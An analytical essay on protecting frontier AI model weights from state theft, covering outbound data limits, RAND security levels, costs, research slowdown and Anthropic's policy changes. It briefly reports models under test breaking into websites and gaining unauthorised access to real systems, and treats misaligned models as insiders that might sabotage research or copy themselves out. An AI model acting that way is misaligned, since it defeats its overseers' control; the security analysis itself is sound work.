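Such a limit takes advantage of the size of the file. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The weights fill 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, they can leave in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit a second, the same file takes a thousand times as long:

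| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | about 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | about 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | about 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | about 185 days |
| 50 kilobits a second | about 10 years |

At the fastest rate, a thief could finish overnight while the security team is away, but at 1 megabit a second the theft would take half a year, giving the team much longer to notice.

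In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits "preliminary" and more experimental than the other controls it described. The limits had required the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which had already helped it detect intrusions. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before somebody noticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the company. It also thought it might eventually have to move the weights to an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside. Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic has come, because the caveats it blacked out in its August 2026 Risk Report may concern these limits.

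The speed limit needs to be in hardware, because an attacker who takes over the software that sets it can raise it. RAND therefore asks for hardware-enforced limits at SL4. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that still holds if every other defence fails and nobody detects the attack. They haven't yet decided what the limit should be.

They also state the method's essential assumption, that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. This may be false for a popular public service. Suppose a model sends its users 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a second. At about four bytes each, that is 320 megabits a second. Any limit that allows this traffic would also let 2 terabytes out in about 14 hours, if a thief could disguise the weights as ordinary answers or use capacity that customers weren't using.

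The method is better suited to a model that works mainly inside the company, which is the case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They expect SL5 to matter most for a lab close to automating AI research, where the best models will be worth more for the research they do than for customer revenue. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is closer to this case than a public chatbot is, because Anthropic could severely restrict the model's traffic without cutting off customers.

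This may be why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits, and both sides could be right about different models. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work.

Even a strict limit leaves several kinds of theft open:

- A patient thief can wait. The SL5 attacker has years, and according to RAND most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them. If nobody is watching, a limit of 1 megabit a second only delays the theft by six months. To stretch it to ten years, the limit would have to be about as slow as an old dial-up modem.
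- A thief who can run code next to the weights can shrink them first. Storing each parameter in half a byte costs some quality but cuts the file, and the waiting time, to a quarter.
- An employee can carry the weights out, because 2 terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Thiergart and colleagues' design even relies on physical drives for large transfers between sites, so the people who handle these drives need as much attention as the cables.
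- A limit at one building does nothing for a copy at another. RAND warns that a less secure copy can undo an otherwise thorough defence, which matters for a developer whose weights also sit in other companies' clouds.
- Some secrets are small. An engineer can explain a better training method in a few sentences. Brundage doubts that companies can affordably protect many secrets of this kind, and for that reason wants to concentrate on weights.

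So the limit works best alongside good detection. It gives the defender time, because a theft that would have taken one night can instead take months, and the attacker has to stay hidden throughout.

### Why SL5 doesn't settle the matter

Even if no company can reach SL5 alone, it doesn't follow that companies should leave targeted state attacks out of their promises. SL4 also covers state attacks, and far more of them, since the leading services can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, according to RAND. Gekker and colleagues estimate that, with private investment, labs could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. If that is roughly right, a company could defend itself against most state operations without waiting for a government.

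Developers can reasonably reply that RAND's levels classify operations rather than countries, and that the attacker decides how much effort to make. A service might well use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the weights of the world's best model. If a standard operation fails, the service can try again with more people and better tools, so a company that spent three years getting to SL4 may still lose its weights.

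SL4 would still be worth having despite this limit. Only a few states can mount a top-priority operation, whereas many intelligence agencies can mount a standard one. A lab at SL4 would therefore have a good chance of keeping out most of the world's services, even if it couldn't keep out the best two or three. To attack the lab, those few would have to give up an operation against another target, such as a foreign ministry or a weapons programme. They would also risk their tools, since a company that catches an intruder can report the software flaw the intruder used. Once the software's maker fixes the flaw, it may be useless against other targets too.

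Brundage suggests that making a model cost much more to steal than to recreate is a more useful goal than perfect protection. A state with its own chips and researchers would then do better to train a model itself. Delay also helps, because a thief who needs six months to copy a model ends up with one that is six months old. RAND's statement about SL5 is a good reason for companies not to promise that no state will ever get the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing to promise anything about state attacks.

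The difficulty of reaching SL5 also can't explain how far the companies have got. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to Daily Sabah. If the report is right, both companies are at least one level below SL4, which private investment could apparently achieve.

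There are some innocent explanations. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not a formal standard, so two assessors could place the same company at different levels. Each level is defined by the attackers a company can stop, so a company can also drop a level without changing anything, as criminals get better tools. Reaching SL4 also takes time. Even a company that had aimed for it since May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, might not have got there by the end of 2026.

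Timing doesn't explain a shortfall at SL3, though, because a year and a half had passed and SL3 was expected to take about a year. Anthropic was also putting in less effort than its own plans allowed for. The ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security, and the figure was 5.2% when Anthropic activated the standard in 2025, including people in "security-adjacent" roles. It may have changed since. The most likely remaining explanation is that companies could do more but consider the drawbacks too great, above all that strict security slows down their research.

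### Governments lose secrets too

Governments have a mixed record of protecting their own secrets. That matters because the claim that companies can't stop a top intelligence service alone suggests that governments could, or at least that their help would be decisive.

Brundage recalls that Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. The theft weakens the case for having the government vet AI researchers. Clearance investigations collect details about people's debts, foreign contacts and personal troubles to judge who might be open to pressure, and a foreign service can use the same details to choose whom to approach. Government vetting would make it harder for a spy to get a job at a lab, but hackers could steal the files it creates on everyone who works there.

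Natanz, the Iranian plant that Stuxnet hit, is a harder case because the defender was a state. Iran treated the site as a national priority, took serious steps to protect it, and had powers over people and places that no AI company will have, yet the attack succeeded. But the Stuxnet attackers had to get a small program into the plant, whereas someone stealing weights has to get terabytes out. Limiting outgoing data, one of a lab's better defences, would not have helped Iran. The attack shows that an air gap can't keep a top service from reaching a system, but it is weaker evidence that the service could get a very large file out.

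RAND also lists several US intelligence agencies as victims, citing 2017 press reports about a serious breach at the NSA and about hacking tools that WikiLeaks said it had obtained from the CIA. These agencies have the classified intelligence, the vetting and the secured sites that AI companies lack.

Such failures make it more plausible that no company can guarantee its weights are safe from a top intelligence service, since agencies that specialise in this work can't guarantee the safety of their own secrets. They also weaken the argument that handing the job to a government would solve the problem. But they don't show that strong security is pointless, because lists of famous breaches leave out the operations that spy agencies abandoned when the target was too difficult.

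Brundage gives two examples of security that has worked. One is nuclear weapons, which states have mostly protected from theft while keeping them ready for use. This took billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years of work. The other is the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations whose digital signatures let a browser check that a website is genuine. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Many of these authorities are private companies, so companies as well as governments can keep very valuable secrets.

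Neither example is very close to model weights. A root key can stay locked away most of the time, while the weights of a popular model have to run all day on thousands of chips. On the other hand, weights are harder to carry off because they are far larger than a key, which fits on a sheet of paper. The owner of a stolen warhead would also eventually notice that it was missing, whereas a developer whose weights have been copied still has every file it had before.

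## What would it cost in money and research speed?

OpenAI and Anthropic could apparently protect their weights better than they do. They most likely hold back because they would have to spend more on staff, buildings and equipment, and because researchers get less done under strict security.

### The bill in money

Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of the total budget of an AI company, or of a larger company's AI division. He had worked on Anthropic's security team and went on to run Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. He gave no method for the figure and warned that it wasn't a well-calibrated estimate.

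He made the guess in February 2024, and it looks high for today's budgets. By April 2025, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*, tech companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in new American data centres. If security took a third of that, it would cost $100 billion of every $300 billion spent. Some security costs grow with the number of chips, since every extra data centre needs guards and every chip needs built-in protections, but a company that buys ten times as many chips doesn't have to vet ten times as many people.

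The first improvements are probably affordable. RAND (2024) recommended seven measures for AI companies to take first, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems. None was in wide use at the time. All seemed feasible within a year, although feasible measures can still be expensive. A year was probably too short for one of the seven, confidential computing, which according to Brundage still couldn't handle production-size weights in early 2025.

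Buildings may be the largest cost, and the amount depends on when a company decides it needs secure ones. TIME reported on a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned that dozens of data centres could become "stranded assets" because nobody can bring them up to the necessary standard once they are built. The article mentions a data centre worth $2 billion, and at that price two dozen stranded sites would come to $48 billion. The loss would be smaller in practice, because a site that isn't safe enough for the most sensitive weights can still run other models.

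The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts facilities and hardware first because companies have to plan them years ahead. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve in months. A company that waits until it has a model worth protecting will therefore pay more, because by then it will have built more data centres that aren't secure enough.

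These figures don't give a sound estimate for SL4 or SL5. It is easier to show that a company will tend to spend too little than to say how much would be enough.

### Why a company spends less than society would want

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, published a simple model of security spending in 2002. In their model, a company chooses how much to spend on security, *z*, so as to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach:

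*S(z)L + z*, where *S(z) = v / (az + 1)*

*L* is what a breach would cost the company. *S(z)* is the chance of a breach if the company spends *z*. It starts at *v* when the company spends nothing and falls as it spends more. The number *a* measures how effective the spending is. Spending 1/*a* halves the chance of a breach, and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before.

The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by a dollar. That happens when *vaL / (az + 1)²* equals 1, which gives *z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a*.

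In an invented example, the chance of theft is 20% without any spending, a theft would cost the company $10 billion, and *a* is 0.01 per $1 million, so the first $100 million halves the chance. Then *vaL* is 20, and the company's best choice is to spend about $347 million, which lowers the chance of theft to 4.5%.

Now suppose the theft would also cost other people $90 billion, for instance because a hostile state uses the model to break into their systems. Economists call this an externality. If the formula includes the full $100 billion, the best amount to spend rises to about $1.3 billion and the chance of theft falls to 1.4%. The extra $967 million would prevent about $3.1 billion of expected losses, but only about $306 million of those would be the company's own, so a company acting in its own interest will stop at $347 million.

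The gap gets worse when protection is harder. Suppose that it takes $2.5 billion to halve the chance of theft, which may be closer to the truth when the thief is a top intelligence service:

| Spending that halves the chance of theft | Best for the company | Best when everyone's losses count |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $347 million | $1.3 billion |
| $2.5 billion | nothing | $4.6 billion |

In the harder case, the first dollar the company spends saves it only 80 cents, so it does best to spend nothing, even though that dollar would save everyone combined $8.

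This would explain why a company that acts in good faith and calculates correctly might protect itself well against criminals but not against states. It also fits Ladish's view that companies had enough incentive to reach SL3, and some perhaps SL4, but not SL5.

The invented values show only how the incentive works. The formula assumes that every dollar helps a little, but half of a defence against a top intelligence service may be worth almost nothing. The company's own loss is also hard to estimate, because after a theft the developer still has its model and its customers may never hear about the theft. If that loss is well below $10 billion, the company has even less reason to spend. The formula also counts only money in *z*. If protection slows research too, the company gives up more than money for each unit of security and will buy less.

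### How strict security slows research

Companies have to hire people and buy equipment for security, but Brundage thinks the larger burden is that security makes everything else take longer. Employees get annoyed at having to carry a company phone, and they would be more annoyed if they had to leave their electronics outside the office.

The most direct effect comes from letting fewer people access the weights. Some employees then find it harder to contribute, and others have to wait for a colleague with access. If a training run goes wrong overnight, five people might be able to look into it instead of fifty.

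Separating teams can slow research in a less visible way. If each team learns only what it needs for its own work, fewer people look at any one problem, and a researcher may spend weeks on something a colleague has already solved. But this measure mostly protects ideas, and Brundage doubts that companies can affordably keep most of their ideas secret. A company that followed his advice could therefore avoid much of this delay. Anthropic seems to have decided otherwise. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to move more of its research into highly secure computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets.

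A company would lose many of its researchers if clearances excluded foreign staff, and the draft SL5 standard would require vetting far more people than the few who handle the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require their highest private clearance for unescorted entry to any area that may contain protected information. Every access point to the secure network is in such an area, so nobody could log in from home. Staff use that network to develop, train and try out models, so a large part of a research department might need the top clearance.

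A private clearance needn't exclude foreign citizens, since it doesn't come from a government. But it involves vetting, close monitoring at work, and restrictions on what people do after leaving. Some good researchers will turn down a job on those terms.

Air-gapping the network affects everyone who works on it. AI researchers constantly download software, data and papers. Under the draft, data from outside has to wait in a separate area until automated checks and a human reviewer have cleared it. The rules are stricter in the "weight enclaves", the isolated inner parts of the network that hold the weights. There the company has to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs, so a researcher can't change a line and rerun it a minute later.

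The draft also requires each enclave to stay within a single building and staff to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule. They speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day by physical delivery. If that doesn't work, the largest model a company can train under SL5 depends on how many chips it can fit in one building.

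Finally, Brundage worries that researchers might get so fed up that they join a competitor down the street or move abroad. Their departure would slow research and also weaken the company's security somewhat, because they would take what they know with them. Of the effects described here, only this one depends on other companies being less strict.

Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official, takes a similar view, although she wants much better protection. According to World Journal, she said in December 2026 that the slower pace makes a company less competitive and has a real economic cost. So a critic and a defender of the companies' position can agree that strict security slows research, but they disagree about whether the delay is worth it.

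In the press coverage, Rosen gives no figure for the slowdown. Brundage gives one only as an illustration, writing that a company would find a measure untenable if it slowed research or product development by 50%. He thinks that most single measures have a much smaller effect and that the serious harm would come from introducing them all at once, which is why companies tighten their security gradually.

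### Who needs the weights?

Most researchers can work through a hardened interface without holding the weights, so the company can lock down the weights with little effect on their work. This is the best reply to the worry that tighter security would restrict researchers' access.

To illustrate how much this could help, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of a lab's research time goes on work that needs direct access to the weights, and that strict security makes this work take twice as long. The lab's research as a whole would then take 10% longer. Security would have to make that tenth of the work take eleven times as long to halve the lab's overall speed.

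The share of work that needs direct access to the weights will differ a lot between fields. Thiergart and colleagues list training, running models, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying the computations inside a model to understand it) as work whose systems need this access. Interpretability researchers probably have the most to lose, because they keep writing new code to look inside the model and an interface can only offer the operations its designers planned for. Strict security could therefore slow some AI safety research more than it slows product work.

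The reply also deals with only one source of delay. Researchers using an interface would still lack an internet connection, work in separated teams and need clearances. How much research slows down therefore depends on what the company is trying to protect. Guarding the weights alone might slow research fairly little, while guarding ideas, code and data as well would slow it much more. The draft standard partly allows for this, since its building requirements depend on whether a company worries only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and stolen research.

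AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, may reduce the access that staff need, because setting an agent's goals and reading its results requires less access than writing and repairing training code by hand. The draft standard places experiments run by AI models on the secure network but outside the weight enclaves. Agents don't need to work from home, and they don't leave for a competitor. If agents did most of the work behind the air gap, strict rules for people would burden the company less than they do now.

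An agent that writes training code affects the model as much as an engineer who writes it, so somebody has to check the code before it runs with access to the weights. Agents can write code much faster than people can review it. If a company insists on human approval, code may wait in a long queue, and if reviewers approve code they haven't read, the company loses much of the protection.

An agent can also be a threat itself. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct kind of insider, one that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the developer's systems. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all reported since July 2026 that models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, and some of the models broke into websites.

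So agents will probably reduce the number of people who need access but add many users that need watching. On cost, this is more good news than bad, because the defences against these agents largely overlap with the defences against states, according to the draft. A company that has to contain its own agents will need much of the same equipment anyway, so it shouldn't count the full cost as money spent on stopping foreign spies.

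### Would state-proof security mean a pause?

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, makes the starkest claim about cost. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives his own views rather than the company's. He writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed programs once models reached its higher thresholds. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds by early 2028.

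He doesn't believe there is a plausible way to build that much protection in that time without pausing AI development, "potentially for years". The only alternative he sees is to put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar, for instance by deploying models only in very limited settings. He thinks either course would be a mistake for Anthropic on the merits.

If he means SL5, Gekker and colleagues support him, since they estimate it would take five years or more. But they estimated two to three years for SL4, so that level may be achievable. Anthropic had not yet worked out what its own standard for such models required, and the claim that only a pause would be enough assumes that the standard means stopping even the best intelligence services.

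Anthropic is also partly responsible for the two-year deadline. It set the requirement for AI research in October 2024, which left more than three years until early 2028. On the same estimates, that is long enough to reach SL4. Karnofsky says the time was hard to use well because the goals for the next level were daunting and abstract. In his account, the company could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve its security step by step and hope it wouldn't need the higher level soon.

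A developer could also put severe restrictions on only its most sensitive models and keep selling the rest. Anthropic has since moved in this direction. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, according to Mathur, and it doesn't plan to release its Model 2. This resembles the limited deployment that Karnofsky described, but without most of the commercial damage. It isn't enough to protect against a top intelligence service, and Anthropic hasn't claimed that it is.

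Karnofsky also argues that security money and effort should go where they reduce risk the most for each unit of "business pain", and he isn't sure that protecting weights is the best way to do that. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built up its security team, which he thinks was good, but it also concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on outgoing data. He calls those limits a fairly good bet, but worries that the focus led Anthropic to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that would make the company safer against all kinds of attack.

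He also believes that Anthropic would probably meet ASL-3 without the limits on outgoing data, as long as the standard leaves out sophisticated insiders. If he is right, the limits look wasteful as a way to meet ASL-3. Their main value may be against the attackers the standard leaves out, so they still look sensible as an early step towards defending against states.

Later news from Anthropic is consistent with his worry about ordinary security. By November 2026 the company had repaired over 18,000 flaws in its own systems, according to Mathur. However, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that number was typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry, so it may reflect the new search tools more than Anthropic's priorities.

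Protecting the weights depends partly on ordinary security, because an intruder has to get in before stealing them, and every unrepaired flaw is a possible way in. Limits on outgoing data help if the intruder gets in anyway. A company needs both kinds of protection, and they compete mainly for the time of a small number of skilled people.

### What tighter security has cost so far

Staffing is the easiest cost to observe. In 2022, Anthropic's entire security team was Ladish and one colleague, both working on security part-time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen people and planned to double soon. From April 2026 the company moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026).

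By November 2026 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. That month it was moving more than 100 others to the same areas, including some senior technical leaders. It hasn't said how many of them will work on security.

If each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, 250 of them cost $250 million a year, an eighth of the price of that $2 billion data centre. The company would lose more by giving up the work these engineers would otherwise have done on models and products.

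Anthropic has also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, Fortune reports. This is a mild version of an air gap, and engineers presumably have to ask for exceptions. But theft was not the company's only concern when it tightened its security that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. It would be hard to say how much of the inconvenience comes from guarding against theft and how much from containing the models.

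Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Daily Sabah, the main purpose was to gain time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment with human values. Amodei called the delay "very substantial in a race" in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January wasn't good enough. According to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

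Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but a much smaller share of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei estimates American companies usually have over the main Chinese ones. If Anthropic lost six weeks every year, it would lose about 12% of its time, well below the 50% that Brundage considered untenable.

The six-week delay is a rough guide to how much security slows research. Some of the delay was for alignment. Anthropic postponed one stage of work on one model, and its researchers could do other things in the meantime. The delay also didn't bring the company to SL4, let alone SL5, so it doesn't show how long a company would have to wait for either. Finally, the account comes from Anthropic itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as a demonstration of its belief in the laws Amodei proposes, which gives him a reason to stress how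 much it gave up.

In February, Karnofsky rejected a slowdown that could last for years, but in November Anthropic accepted a short one, partly to protect its weights. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. The company evidently accepts some delay for the sake of security, so it disagrees with its critics about how much delay to accept.

Some of these costs should fall. Deutscher reports that Anthropic is replacing outside software with its own code to make its weights harder to steal. This would once have taken many engineers, but Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now does part of the work. People will still have to check what it writes.

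Brundage gives the older example of single sign-on, which lets employees reach all their work systems with one login. It made companies more secure and also made life easier for their staff. He thinks AI companies could similarly reduce the burden of protecting weights if each worked on a different part of the problem and published its results. One useful project would be a free, well-documented design for a hardened interface. He expects that very good security will always impose some burden, but he doesn't think anyone will know how small that burden can get until companies try.

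## Would a company that acted alone fall behind?

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would have mattered much less if every competitor had stopped for as long. A developer can therefore think that protection against states is worthwhile and still refuse to take it on alone. Anthropic has officially reasoned this way since February 2026, when it rewrote its policy on catastrophic risk.

### What Anthropic stopped promising

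Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that this implied Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that language when it rewrote the policy.

Anthropic's new policy lists what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Security at roughly RAND's SL4 appears only in the industry list, and Anthropic left it there in the July 2026 version.

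By April, Anthropic had launched its promised research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's pair of posts about the policy's rewrite, lists some of the dates. Anthropic aims for a broad improvement in security by July 2027, but thinks models could automate AI research as early as the start of that year. The models that states would most want to steal could therefore arrive several months before the improvement.

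thezvi also points out what the split implies. If the industry's list describes what it takes to keep everyone safe, then a company that does less isn't doing enough. Anthropic could answer that no single company can keep the total risk low, however strict it is with itself.

The old policy also let Anthropic weaken its safeguards. The first version, from 2023, said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this to any case where a competitor was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the promise was always conditional, but that Anthropic has reversed the default. It used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if others didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen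 them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

thezvi objects that the old exit only let Anthropic follow a careless competitor across a threshold, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first. This is a real loosening, because a company that crosses first can't say that somebody else has already created the risk.

Anthropic would set the level of security by the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so members wouldn't have to guard their model weights against each other. A foreign state that joined and kept the rules would no longer count as a threat, so an agreement could in principle provide some of the protection of a very expensive defence.

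### The three grounds for the change

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic blamed ambiguous evidence, an anti-regulatory political climate, and requirements that are very hard for a company to meet alone.

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Instead, it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached the threshold. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

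Anthropic wrote that governments had acted slowly and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. It still thought effective government involvement was achievable, but as a long-term project. It therefore couldn't count on a law to hold its competitors to the same standard.

These two grounds explain why Anthropic expected to be alone, but they don't make the weights less worth stealing. When Anthropic was unsure in May 2025 whether a model needed ASL-3 protection, it applied it as a precaution and later found the cost reasonable. So the case for treating state-level security differently depends mostly on how hard it is to achieve.

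Anthropic cites RAND's statement that SL5, the top level, is not currently possible. This is good evidence that one company can't reach SL5 alone. But Anthropic asks the industry for something close to SL4, and it hasn't shown that one company can't reach that level alone. Gekker and colleagues estimate that labs could reach SL4 in two to three years with private investment.

Anthropic also admits in the announcement that when it wrote the original policy, it recognised that some later safeguards, such as making its models robust against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It hoped that by the time these were needed, the world would see the danger and governments would help. If so, the policy's hardest requirements depended on others from the start, although few readers seem to have understood this.

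Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective problem is real, but they argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should push for regulation harder than it does. They also say Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, for instance a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals. This second suggestion suits security well, because a company can promise to spend a certain share of its budget on stopping state attackers without promising to succeed, and it knows the cost in advance.

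Anthropic's reasoning is also still a forecast. The company fears that a careful developer will pause while careless ones carry on, and that the developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace while the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In February Anthropic wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in July.

### Conditional promises at other companies

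Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind makes promises that depend on its competitors. In the February 2025 framework where it argued that one company's security does little good alone, it also wrote that whether it adopts the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks from its models, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

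Google DeepMind's reason applies directly to theft, because a state that can't steal from one lab can try another. OpenAI's applies less well, because a competitor's careless release reduces the value of protecting OpenAI's weights only if the released system is about as capable as OpenAI's own. Neither company wrote its clause specifically about states, and both may have changed the wording since.

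### One lab among four

One company may do little for the world by improving its own security. Suppose four labs have equally valuable models, and a hostile state has a 30% chance of stealing each one. The state then has a 76% chance of getting at least one model (1 − 0.7⁴). If one lab cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to about 67% (1 − 0.95 × 0.7³).

| Labs that cut their risk to 5% | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
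|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| One | 67% |
| Two | 56% |
| Three | 40% |
| All four | 19% |

The first lab to act lowers the total by about 9 percentage points and the last by about 21, though each makes the same effort. A lab that cared only about the total would therefore have more reason to act once others had acted. This is a good argument for conditional promises and for laws that bind everyone.

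The numbers are invented, and the result depends on several assumptions. One is that the thefts are independent, but the same intelligence service may attack all four labs with the same tools. In the extreme case where its tools work against all of them or none, the total risk is 30%, and one lab's improvement doesn't change it as long as another lab stays vulnerable. Another is that a state that fails at one lab doesn't try harder elsewhere, which it probably would. Dropping either assumption makes Anthropic's case stronger.

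The most important assumption is that the models are equally valuable. Dropping it has the opposite effect, because an improvement by the best lab then reduces the expected harm by more. Suppose that stealing the best lab's model would do 100 units of harm, stealing any of the other three would do 20, and the state does only as much harm as the best model it has stolen allows. If each lab has a 30% risk of theft, the expected harm is about 39 units. If the best lab cuts its risk to 5%, the expected harm falls by more than half, to about 17. When all four models are worth 100, the same improvement reduces the expected harm by only about a ninth.

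The collective argument is therefore weakest for a company that is clearly ahead. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 may put it in that position, although outsiders can't compare it with competitors' unreleased models. The argument also covers only the risk of at least one theft. If different states steal different models, each theft can do additional harm, so a lab that protects its weights prevents some harm even if another lab has already lost a model.

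### Does speed help if a state steals the result?

In Situational Awareness, an essay series written when GPT-4 was still a leading model, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a fast lab with poor security isn't really ahead of a foreign state, because the state can copy whatever the lab produces. He would rather American labs develop new methods at 90% of their current speed and keep them than develop them at full speed and lose them all.

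He takes the commercial pressure seriously. Security that slows one lab by 10% may put it at a disadvantage against the others, even if the country would be better off if every lab accepted the same burden. He calls this a "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin something they share because each gains by taking a little more. His diagnosis is close to Anthropic's, but he denies that security would make the United States lose its lead over China.

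An example shows when he is right. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a foreign state, which has a 50% chance of stealing the lab's model. A theft would wipe out the lead, so the average lead is two months. If the lab delays its work by *d* months to improve security, and this lowers the chance of theft to 10%, the average lead becomes 0.9 × (4 − *d*). This is more than two months as long as *d* is less than about 1.8.

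In general, if the lead is *L* months and security lowers the chance of theft from *p* to *q*, the longest delay worth accepting is

*L × (1 − (1 − p) / (1 − q))*

A longer lead justifies a longer delay. Nine months is the middle of the range Amodei gives for American companies' lead over the main Chinese ones. With that lead, the same reduction in risk would be worth a delay of up to four months.

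But a delay helps only if the added security works, and Aschenbrenner himself reports that a senior security expert thought China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash program, if it made stealing them its top priority. If the delay lowers the chance of theft only from 50% to 40%, a lab with a four-month lead should accept at most about 20 days. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's six-week delay would have to cut the risk from 50% to below about 24% to be worthwhile with a four-month lead, or to below about 41% with a nine-month lead. Nobody outside the company can say whether it did, and the delay also had other purposes.

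The formula also assumes that a thief catches up completely. A state may lack the chips to run the model widely, or the knowledge to improve it. If theft halves the four-month lead instead of erasing it, the longest delay worth accepting falls from 1.8 months to about 0.8. Aschenbrenner didn't think GPT-4's weights would have helped China much without the methods behind them, and he considered stolen research ideas more important. He expects weights to become far more useful to a thief once a model can do AI research itself.

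Unlike a single delay, a permanent slowdown adds up. A lab working at 90% of its normal speed loses about 1.2 months a year to a competitor at full speed, so in the original example it would use up its 1.8 months after about a year and a half. Aschenbrenner argues that a lab loses less time by starting early. He expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks a lab building it from nothing will lose more time than one that has improved step by step.

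### Ahead of whom?

Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI is separate from its position relative to Chinese labs, though developers often talk about "the lead" as if there were only one. If China copies Anthropic's weights, Chinese labs catch up, but OpenAI gets nothing. Better security therefore protects Anthropic's lead over Chinese labs but doesn't improve its position against OpenAI, and the delay it causes hurts Anthropic against both.

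Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead of China and two months ahead of OpenAI, and that theft would erase its lead over China. It accepts a delay of about 1.5 months that lowers its risk of theft from 50% to 10%. Its average lead over China rises from two months to 2.25, but its lead over OpenAI shrinks from two months to half a month. The delay makes sense for national security but looks very bad commercially.

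Anthropic's lead over China also depends on OpenAI's security. If China stole OpenAI's model, it would be only as far behind Anthropic as OpenAI is. With a 50% chance of that theft, the longest security delay that still increases Anthropic's average lead over China falls from 1.8 months to about 1.3. A competitor's weak security therefore makes a company's own security less valuable, even against the foreign state.

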